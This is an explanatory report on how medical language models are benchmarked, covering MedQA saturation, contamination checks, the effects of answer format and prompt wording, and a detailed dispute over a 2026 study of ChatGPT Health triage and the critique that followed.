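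MedQA scores have also risen since the study. TechTarget reports that in a later test run by OpenEvidence, the company's own model answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The questions were not the same 500, but with every system above 99%, this exam can no longer help a hospital choose between them. The *Nature Medicine* study remains good evidence that doctors preferred three particular models to two particular products in February 2026, but it does not show that building a product for medicine is a waste of effort.

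### Reporting only the best of several models

Researchers who test several models may be tempted to report only the best one in the abstract. Its score is usually too high, because the top scorer in any one test tends to have benefited from luck as well as ability. Suppose five models would each get 80% of cases right in the long run, and a team tests them on 50 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 86%. With 500 cases, it will average about 82%. The effect is smaller with real models because they tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

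Reviewers can carry this inflation into their summaries. Matsuoka and colleagues got an average accuracy of 0.73 when they used the mean of all the models in each study, but 0.78 when they used only the best one. Some of that difference is real, since some models are better than others. But a user would get the higher figure only by knowing in advance which model would do best. The review of diagnostic accuracy mentioned above took the best model from each study that tested several, so it probably overstates how well the models did compared with clinicians.

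It makes sense for a hospital to choose the best model if it intends to use it. To avoid overstating that model's performance, the evaluation should report every model's score, then test the winner again on new cases and use the second score as the estimate.

### What a paper must record for a rerun

Anyone can check whether an old result still holds by repeating the test on a current model, provided the paper describes the original test well enough. The percentages below come from the audit by Ko and colleagues.

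| What to record | Why a rerun needs it | Share of 159 papers that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | One name can cover several snapshots | 96.9% gave a version |
| Date of each query | It narrows down which model was behind a product's name | 50.9% |
| Settings | They change how random the answers are and how long the model works on them | not counted |
| Full prompt, including any system prompt | Hidden or standing instructions change the answer | 49.1% gave the exact prompt |
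| Search and retrieval tools | A model that can look up an answer is taking a different test | 6.3% covered web access |
| Number of runs, and how the team combined them | The same question can produce different answers | 15.1% addressed random variation |

The most familiar setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. At zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on such models disclosed whether this mode was on. Vishwanath and colleagues reported much of what someone would need to rerun their tests of general-purpose models. They gave the dated GPT-5.2 snapshot and the month of access, and stated that the temperature was zero and search was on.

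Some of this information is unavailable for consumer chatbots. In the five-chatbot study, Copilot did not show which model it was using, and companies seldom publish their system prompts. Researchers can still record the product name, the version shown on screen, the route of access and the date, and state what they could not verify, as *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* did.

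Once a company withdraws a closed model, other researchers cannot repeat the test on it, even with a complete record of how it was done. Researchers should therefore publish all the questions and the full text of every answer, so that others can regrade the old answers and put the same questions to whatever model patients are using by then.

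## Where the test cases come from: exams, invented cases and patient records

Researchers test medical language models on exam questions, vignettes written by clinicians, cases generated by language models, and the records of real patients.

| Source | Cost | Privacy | Realism | Certainty of the reference answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Almost nothing | No risk | Low | High, apart from a few errors in the key | The model has seen the question, or the options give the answer away |
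| Vignettes by clinicians | Hours of expert time | No risk if invented | Moderate | Fairly high if several clinicians agree | The case is too tidy |
| Cases generated by a model | Very low, until a clinician checks them | No risk unless the model works from records | Uncertain | Low until a clinician checks it | Textbook patients, and errors in both case and answer |
| Real patient data | High: permissions, removal of names, secure computers | Serious risk | High | Often low, because the record shows only what a doctor decided | The notes reveal the answer, or reflect one hospital's habits |

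Exams are appealing largely because they are cheap to use. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) put 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to twelve models for about $61 in usage fees. The questions and answers already existed, and a program could do the marking. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from exams, most often MedQA.

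### What a tidy vignette leaves out

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA and includes a sample question about a 27-year-old man with pain when urinating. He recently had unprotected sex with a woman he met in a bar. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grew nothing. The model has to choose between lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis.

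This question starts after most of a doctor's work is done. A real patient might say only that it burns when he pees. The patient here has a girlfriend, so he might not mention the woman in the bar unless a doctor asked tactfully. Someone also had to examine him, choose the urine tests and decide which facts to record. The vignette contains a few distractions, such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, but a hospital record may contain years of irrelevant details. Alaa and colleagues used software to count the medical concepts in each text and found far more in real clinical notes than in MedQA vignettes.

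Models do worse when they must do this work themselves, as in the comparison of vignettes and conversations described earlier. Raman and colleagues cite another study, by Hager and colleagues, in which performance was up to 15% lower on cases from hospital records than on licensing exams.

Tidy vignettes also have advantages. Every model receives the same facts, and the author can include an emergency that a clinic might see once in five years. Clinicians can write about the conditions they actually treat, as they did for the Kenyan vignettes. A vignette is a good test of whether a model recognizes a disease from a clear description, but it doesn't test whether the model would have obtained that description itself.

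Some researchers test whether a model asks for the right information by having a second model play the patient. In *ProMed* (2025), the simulated patient receives a list of facts, answers only from that list and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. The model under test may ask up to ten questions before it must answer. Real patients, however, also misremember, misunderstand and change the subject.

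Models can also write whole cases. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to turn MedQA questions and their answers into conversations between a patient and a doctor. A team can produce thousands of cases this way in an afternoon. But the model writes each case from a known diagnosis, so the invented patient is likely to mention the symptoms that point to it. If the model gets a disease wrong, the case and its reference answer may contain the same error, and a tested model that makes that error will score well. A clinician therefore needs to check at least a random sample of the cases, which takes up some of the time saved.

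### Records of real patients

Real patient records include the messy details that invented cases leave out, but the correct answer is rarely certain. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MR-Bench, from 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task, they hid part of a patient's medication list and had the model pick the missing drugs from eight options. In the other, the model picked the procedures the patient underwent. GPT-5 did best, with 54.4% on drugs and 73.8% on procedures, an average of 64.1%.

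The correct answer was whatever the hospital's doctors had prescribed, and another competent doctor might have chosen differently, so GPT-5 would not necessarily prescribe wrongly for almost half of these patients. Some of the errors could still have been serious, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included wrong options that interact dangerously with the right one. A panel of doctors would have to review the errors to tell reasonable alternatives from dangerous ones.

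Patient records can also contain the answer. A discharge summary often names the final diagnosis and treatment, so a model may only need to copy them. Ren and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4o to extract only the history of the current illness, past illnesses, allergies and the drugs the patient was taking on admission. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the test used records a model had already processed.

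Privacy rules keep most records inside the hospital that produced them, so researchers reuse the few collections they can share. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that almost all language models trained on clinical text had used the same collection, MIMIC-III. It holds about two million notes from the intensive care unit of a single Boston hospital, written between 2001 and 2012. MR-Bench draws on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Results from such patients may not apply to a village clinic, or even to another hospital's intensive care unit.

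### MedQA: from a hard test to a ceiling

Jin and colleagues collected 61,097 exam questions for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The 12,723 English questions came from real and mock exams that were free to read online. The team set aside 1,273 of these as the test set, which is what most papers mean by MedQA. To comply with copyright law, they deleted one randomly chosen wrong option from each question, leaving four.

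The best program tested in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. GPT-5 reached 95.84%, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). When Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first with 94.7%, and all fourteen exceeded the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. Scores on other exams are similarly high. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam.

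Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the test. Clinicians who rechecked the whole MedQA test set for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) found that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information and 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key. That is about 48 and 37 questions, while the two leading models in September 2026 each missed 68. A difference of one or two points between top models may therefore be due to faulty questions. A perfect score on the uncorrected test would be a bad sign, because a model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the key to get it.

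Ren and colleagues give examples of questions with missing information. One refers to a part of the spinal cord "indicated by the arrow", but MedQA contains no pictures. Another requires the number that marks a certain zone on a slide of a boy's spleen. Without the slide, a model can only guess the number or recall it.

Models can often answer questions about medical images without seeing the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that researchers had selected because nobody should be able to answer them without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, which is still well above chance. It must have used clues in the text and the options, or have seen the questions before.

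### Changing the options and the wording

Researchers have altered exam questions to try to learn how models get them right. If a model works out the answer from the facts of the case, changes that leave those facts alone should make little difference.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

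| Model | Original questions (% correct) | Changed questions (% correct) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models were matching familiar patterns. But the changed question is also harder, because the model has to reject three plausible options instead of recognizing one good one, and "none of the above" is rarely right in ordinary exams. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a similar drop in accuracy outside medicine, from 63.2% to 28.5%. Accuracy rose back to 57.7% after some extra training on this kind of option, which suggests that the models often had enough knowledge to answer correctly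 but tended not to choose "none of the above."

Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that Bedi and colleagues classed as reasoning models. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the drop would probably be smaller today.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a related test on newer models. They removed the options from 2,576 questions in MedQA and two similar collections, and had another model compare each free-text answer with the answer key. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the most accurate, but its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 66%.

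Recent models thus still do much better when they can see the options. The size of the 31-point drop is harder to interpret, because some exam questions make little sense without the options. In another of the MedQA samples, a man has signs of a fatal nerve disease, and the question is which option is "most likely associated with the cause". The right option is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. A neurologist who couldn't see the options might name the disease correctly and still be marked wrong. No doctors took the test in both forms, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped.

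A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly from the options alone. For *PersianMedQA* (2025), researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the four options from Iranian exam questions, and it chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%, where an option that mentions informed consent is usually more likely to be correct than one that involves withholding information from the patient.

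Some models' answers also depend on the order of the options. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. The model chose option A for 45.9% of the questions, although A was right for only 32.2%.

Rewording seems to do less damage. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that replacing medical terms with equivalent ones had little effect on average, though it sometimes changed an answer. When the researchers reworded a MedQA question about a woman with lupus and a blood clot, two of four models switched from the right option to a wrong one. Adding a false claim to the question was more harmful.

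For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues instead wrote 100 new questions in which the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five doctors averaged 66%. The questions exposed specific errors, such as OpenAI's o1 recommending that blood pressure be measured on the forehead. But because Kim and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, the scores do not show how often a model would fail with ordinary patients. The models also all date from early 2025 or before.

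Together, these experiments show that many correct exam answers depend partly on the multiple-choice options. But even without options, the average model answered half of the questions correctly, so the experiments don't show that models merely match patterns.

### Contamination and how to test for it

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score by an amount that can easily be calculated from the share of the test the model has memorized. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test and would answer 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly. It gets all of the memorized fifth right and 70% of the rest, so it scores 76% instead of 70%.

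Outsiders can't see the training data of closed models, so they have to look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. The simplest check is to search the web for the questions. MedQA's questions were online before MedQA existed, so any developer that trains on large parts of the web has probably collected some of them. But finding a question online doesn't prove that a particular model has memorized it.

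A better check is to reword the questions and see whether scores fall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The researchers searched online for copies of some questions, then gave six models original and reworded versions of others. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, two subjects in which they had found many copies. This suggests that the models may have seen some of the questions in training, although rewording can also make a question less clear.

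Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the original question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question in 26.8% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 9.3%. On average, the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others.

If memorization caused all of that difference, it would add about 2 points to Qwen's overall score (26.8% of 7.4), too little to explain a score above 90%. But the method can err in both directions. A good model may use an unusual set of options to guess a question it has never seen, and a model may recognize a question it can't reproduce.

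The most convincing check is to write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the new and old ones. The new questions must be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to ensure without also testing them on people.

### Private test sets

A hospital can avoid most of this problem by testing models on its own records or on questions it has never published, but outsiders then have to trust the hospital. Clinicians could find the faulty questions in MedQA only because MedQA is public. A private test with as many errors could stay in use for years, and a company that sells a medical chatbot could choose private questions that suit its product. UpToDate made a milder version of this complaint about the unpublished questions in the NYU study.

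The test questions are also hard to keep secret. Testing a closed model through an API means sending them to its developer, so the hospital needs an agreement that the developer won't retain or train on them.

MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, withholds the answers to its official test set. Researchers must submit their answers for scoring, which is less convenient than using a public key. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used 1,000 questions from a part of the collection whose answers are public, and so gave up the protection that the hidden answers were meant to provide.

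An evaluator with a private test set can reduce the need for trust by having an independent group inspect the questions, publishing a random sample of them, and releasing the rest once replacements are ready. Alternatively, Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals privately check whether scores on a public benchmark predict performance on their own records and publish only the result, so no patient data would have to leave the hospital.

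### An audit of 56 benchmarks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria, from the choice of task to long-term maintenance, and found that 49 of the benchmarks (88%) failed to address contamination. Simple precautions exist, such as using only material from after a given date or adding a unique string of characters to the files so that developers can recognize and exclude them.

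The audit also found that the data in 37 benchmarks (66%) were not diverse or representative enough, 31 (55%) had no clear audit or expert review of their data, and 25 (45%) were designed without safety and fairness built in.

Chen and colleagues had a language model propose the scores from each benchmark's published documents, and three researchers then corrected them. The researchers may have kept some scores they would not have given on their own. The audit also couldn't detect checks that teams carried out but never described. The 88% therefore reflects only documented precautions, so some of those 49 benchmarks may be free of contamination. The importance of each criterion also depends on the test. Half the benchmarks did not follow a formal medical standard such as the ICD, the international list of disease codes. That is a serious fault in a test of billing codes but a minor one in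 a test of bedside manner.

### Whether exam scores predict anything else

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a benchmark before using it to judge models. If people take a high MedQA score to mean that a model has usable medical knowledge, the score should predict how well the model performs when caring for real patients requires that knowledge. Psychologists call this criterion validity and treat it as one kind of evidence for construct validity. Another kind is coverage, which means that the questions represent clinical work. MedQA's coverage is poor because it has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

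To test whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases, Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten notes, all from one large hospital, in which the doctor's plan included the same diagnosis or drug. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the real cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. When GPT-4 had answered a MedQA question correctly, it got the matching real cases right 29% of the time, hardly more than its 28% overall. Across the seven models in the published results, the correlation between the two scores is about zero.

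The experiment was a demonstration and has clear weaknesses. GPT-4 often did not answer the real cases, which lowered its score. Without GPT-4 the correlation rises to about 0.2, but six or seven models are too few for a reliable estimate. Two cases with the same diagnosis may also differ greatly in difficulty, and the real cases had no answer options.

The review by Gong and colleagues supports the same concern with a wider range of tests. It classed 21 of its 39 benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. Models scored much lower on the tests of practice, but the percentages are not directly comparable. For example, the 60% for HealthBench comes from awarding points for parts of an answer, while the figure of about 70% for MedAgentBench comes from counting completed tasks. Ten of the 39 benchmarks also had too little reported about their methods for a full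 assessment.

Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of test more directly by running the same small models on both. MedGemma 4B is a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B with extra medical training. It scored higher than the original on MedQA (59.7% against 46.2%) but lower on MR-Bench (26.9% against 37.1%). A developer who looked only at the exam would have chosen the worse model for the hospital task. However, several models based on Llama improved on both tests after medical training.

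Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test can rank models usefully even if its scores do not predict performance in a clinic. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, offer the best evidence for this. They ranked 71 models by accuracy on 1,100 exam-style questions, then compared the ranking with those from other medical evaluations. Excluding ties, the exam ranking and users' votes on medical answers favored the same model in about 78% of pairs. Agreement with MedHELM was about 87%, although only six models appeared in both. For summarizing clinical notes, agreement was about 35%, below the 50% expected from random ranking, but with only 14 models the difference could be due to chance.

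The two findings may differ because of the models each team compared. Luo and colleagues included everything from very small models to some of the largest, and almost any sensible test can distinguish between those. A hospital usually has to choose between a few strong models, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the top four scored too closely to separate on any of the four benchmarks. A hospital can use an exam to draw up a shortlist, but it needs a test closer to the intended work to choose from that list.

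Ranking models also requires testing them under the same conditions. MedGemma 4B's 59.7% came from a five-option version of MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who used four options and different instructions, reported 85.6% for a model of the same name. A reader who compared one model's score from the first paper with another model's score from the second could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

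Benchmarks can also reveal failures, and low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Llama 3.1 8B missed about a third of the MedQA questions, which is reason enough not to rely on it for diagnosis, however well it might do in conversation. All twelve models in the main comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. A clinician could read those in a few days and find out which show a gap in the models' knowledge and which have a wrong answer in the key.

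## How the prompt and the answer format change the result

A prompt contains the case, the question and any instructions about how to answer. Two teams can give the same case to the same model and get different results because one asked for a multiple-choice answer and the other for advice. An evaluator makes four choices about the prompt and the answer, and each should match the way people will use the system.

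| Choice | Simpler option, and a use it suits | More demanding option, and a use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One fixed prompt: software that always sends the same instructions | Several wordings: a chatbot that people address in their own words |
| Runs | One run per case: an average over many cases | Repeated runs: the risk of error in a particular dangerous case |
| Exchange | A single message: a tool that reads a form once | A conversation: a chatbot that can ask questions |
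| Answer | Fixed options: a system that sorts patients into queues | Free text: advice that a person will read |

Using the same prompt for every model and case keeps the test consistent, but the score may depend on how that prompt is worded. Testing several wordings shows how much the score changes, though it also produces more answers to grade.

Repeated runs are worth paying for mainly when a rare mistake would be serious. If a model gives dangerous advice in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have a 35% chance. To estimate an average over many cases, a team usually learns more by spending the money on additional cases.

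A single message is easier to repeat exactly than a conversation, where the patient's next line depends on what the model asks. But Pu and colleagues found that consumer chatbots do ask questions, so a test that forbids questions leaves out something the product normally does.

A program can read the letter from a multiple-choice answer, but somebody has to decide what a free-text answer recommends. Advice like "see a doctor today, or go to hospital if it gets worse" may fit none of the researchers' categories.

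All of these choices mattered in a dispute about ChatGPT Health in 2026.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. The best-known result in their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the case required.

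The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The team then varied each of these 60 versions in 16 ways, using every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message included someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. They entered each of the 960 prompts into ChatGPT Health once, through the ordinary website, and started a new conversation each time.

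Under the prompt printed in the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

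Three physicians on the team separately decided how urgent each vignette was, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.90 out of 1. All three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, which probably helped them agree. They accepted only one letter as correct for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half.

Among vignettes with a single correct letter, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93% of responses when the correct answer was B, 77% when it was C, 48% when it was D, and 35% when it was A. For most patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor.

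### How many emergencies the 52% rests on

The emergency room was the only correct answer in four of the 60 vignettes. These four describe two patients, each with and without test results. One has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Testing these four vignettes under 16 conditions produced 64 responses, of which 33 recommended option C instead of the emergency room (option D).

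The supplement breaks down the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses with test results and 15 of 16 without them. For the ketoacidosis patient, the counts were 5 of 16 and 0 of 16. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the asthma case, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

That attack was serious but not obviously life-threatening. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and tests showed slightly raised carbon dioxide, which the team took as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's answer also mentioned the carbon dioxide, but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

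A different choice of cases would have produced a very different percentage. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including them would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%, although the team ran them more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model. The physicians had accepted either C or D for 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the gut. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of those responses. If the physicians had accepted only D for these scenarios, the original 52% would have been about 70%.

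Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that required emergency care. It mentions the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions but not the two emergency patients. According to the study's peer review file, a reviewer raised this problem before publication, objecting that the model wasn't really being tested 960 times if most of the variations made no difference to its answers.

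### What a friend's opinion changed

Half of the prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Such a remark could cause what psychologists call anchoring, where an opinion that someone hears early pulls their own judgement towards it. In vignettes with two acceptable letters, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%).

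Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds of a shift are the number of shifted answers divided by the number of unshifted ones, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The published figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a given vignette. Such estimates are larger when answers to some vignettes shift much more easily than answers to others.

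The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, so the 11.7 does not mean that a dismissive friend makes ChatGPT Health 11.7 times as likely to miss an emergency. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the vignettes whose only correct answer was C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13%) than without one (18%), a difference that could be due to chance.

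Adding normal test results had a more worrying effect. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. The answer format can't explain this difference, because both versions required a letter as the answer.

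The team then wrote scenarios for five more suicidal patients and tested them in the same way. Including the two original patients, there were seven patients and 14 vignettes, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the vignettes. The supplement supports the team's claim that the banner was unpredictable, but gives weaker support to their claim that it appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses when they had no method in mind and 16 of 96 when they did, and in each group a single scenario accounted for every appearance.

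### The critique: letters against free text

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the prompt caused much of the measured failure. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in their region, so they used APIs to test five models instead: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

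In the study's asthma attack case, the answer format changed how often three models recommended emergency care. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in free text, each recommended it in all 25 runs. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This is strong evidence that a format can create an error, because nothing else about the prompt changed. But it comes from one vignette, and 25 runs show how reliably a model handles that patient but don't show how it would handle another. The vignette was one of 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction, not one of the originals. Across all 17, natural messages with free-text answers scored 70.1% and the exam-style prompt scored 63.6%, a much smaller gap. That comparison also changed several things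 at once, including the system prompt.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran a second, better study. They gave six models the 60 original vignettes without the added remarks or obstacles. They also asked a language model to rewrite each vignette in the style of a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency. This time free text did slightly worse overall, and much worse on the four emergency vignettes.

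| Prompt and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Much of the 50% depends on how the graders classified the answers, so it doesn't clearly confirm the original headline. The graders were two language models that converted each free-text answer into a letter. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the graders often assigned C. Their grades also differed. For the original wording of this case, one grader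 classified one of six answers as recommending emergency care, and the other classified five that way.

Free text also let the models give conditional advice and ask questions, which the original prompt had forbidden. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. A fair test of such answers would supply the missing information and wait for the model's next reply, but neither team did this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations with the patient's answers scripted in advance, so that every model that asks about glucose receives the same number.

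The paper's conclusion also changed. The title of an earlier version, which contained only the first study, attributed the triage failures to the format and "not model capability". The current version has "not only" instead, and it no longer supports the general claim that natural conversation restores triage performance.

The critique also contains evidence that the format doesn't explain the whole result. The team gave GPT-5.2 the original prompt for the asthma patient without test results, in all 16 conditions. It chose the emergency room every time, whereas ChatGPT Health, running on the smaller GPT-5 mini, had chosen it once. The text was identical, so the difference must come from the model, the product around it or chance, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

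Claude Opus 4.6 received the same 16 prompts, plus the 16 for ketoacidosis without test results. It recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight prompts that included no remark from someone else, but in only one of the eight that did. Anchoring may therefore be more dangerous in some models than the ChatGPT Health results suggest.

### Replies and later tests

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to the critique, but they had already defended requiring the model to answer with a letter during peer review. One reviewer said the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the model answer in its own words. The team replied that fixed options made the scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation. The disagreement between the critique's two graders supports this. The team confirmed that they had tried no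 other wording and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

OpenAI objected to the study's lack of conversation. Its spokesperson told Digital Health Insights that ChatGPT Health is meant for exchanges in which users add context through follow-up questions. Pulse Today reports a similar statement, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a system that fails with clear, complete information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real patients give. That is plausible for a single message but less convincing for a conversation, where a chatbot can ask for missing information.

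In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), including two members of the original team, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, the tool for doctors included in the comparison with general-purpose models. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergency responses, and the remarks by other people had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.08). It declined to choose a letter in 65 cases, all of them mild and without test results. So the prompt does not make every product fail, although the 12.5% comes from the same two patients as the 52%.

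Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

### What each side established

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health itself repeatedly told someone with a worsening asthma attack that seeing a doctor within two days would be soon enough. That advice was dangerous if the study's physicians judged the case correctly, but the physician who audited answers for the critique did not think the emergency room was the only defensible answer for this patient. Either way, two patients are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

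Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the answer format can create or remove an error in the same model, so a failure rate from a single template should not be quoted as a fixed property of the model. They did not show that ChatGPT Health would have given the asthma patient better advice in free text, though anyone with access to the product could have checked this with a few dozen messages.

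An error that depends on the answer format still matters if users encounter that format. Suppose a clinic's booking software asks GPT-5.2 for one of four urgency codes and puts each patient in the matching queue. In the critique's asthma case, the model would usually choose the wrong queue, and the patient would not benefit from the excellent advice it gives in free text. A frightened person who types "just tell me, hospital or not?" restricts a chatbot in much the same way. The forced-letter test is realistic for booking software like this, while the free-text result is closer to what people see in ordinary chatbot use, provided the grader reads the advice carefully before assigning it a letter.

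### How large these effects are in other tests

The answer format often makes only a modest difference over a large set of cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 invented psychiatric cases. When the models chose from four defined levels of urgency, they were right 53.2% of the time and recognized 94.4% of emergencies. When they wrote a one-sentence recommendation instead, the figures were 58.9% and 96.2%. The second prompt also left out the definitions of the levels, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

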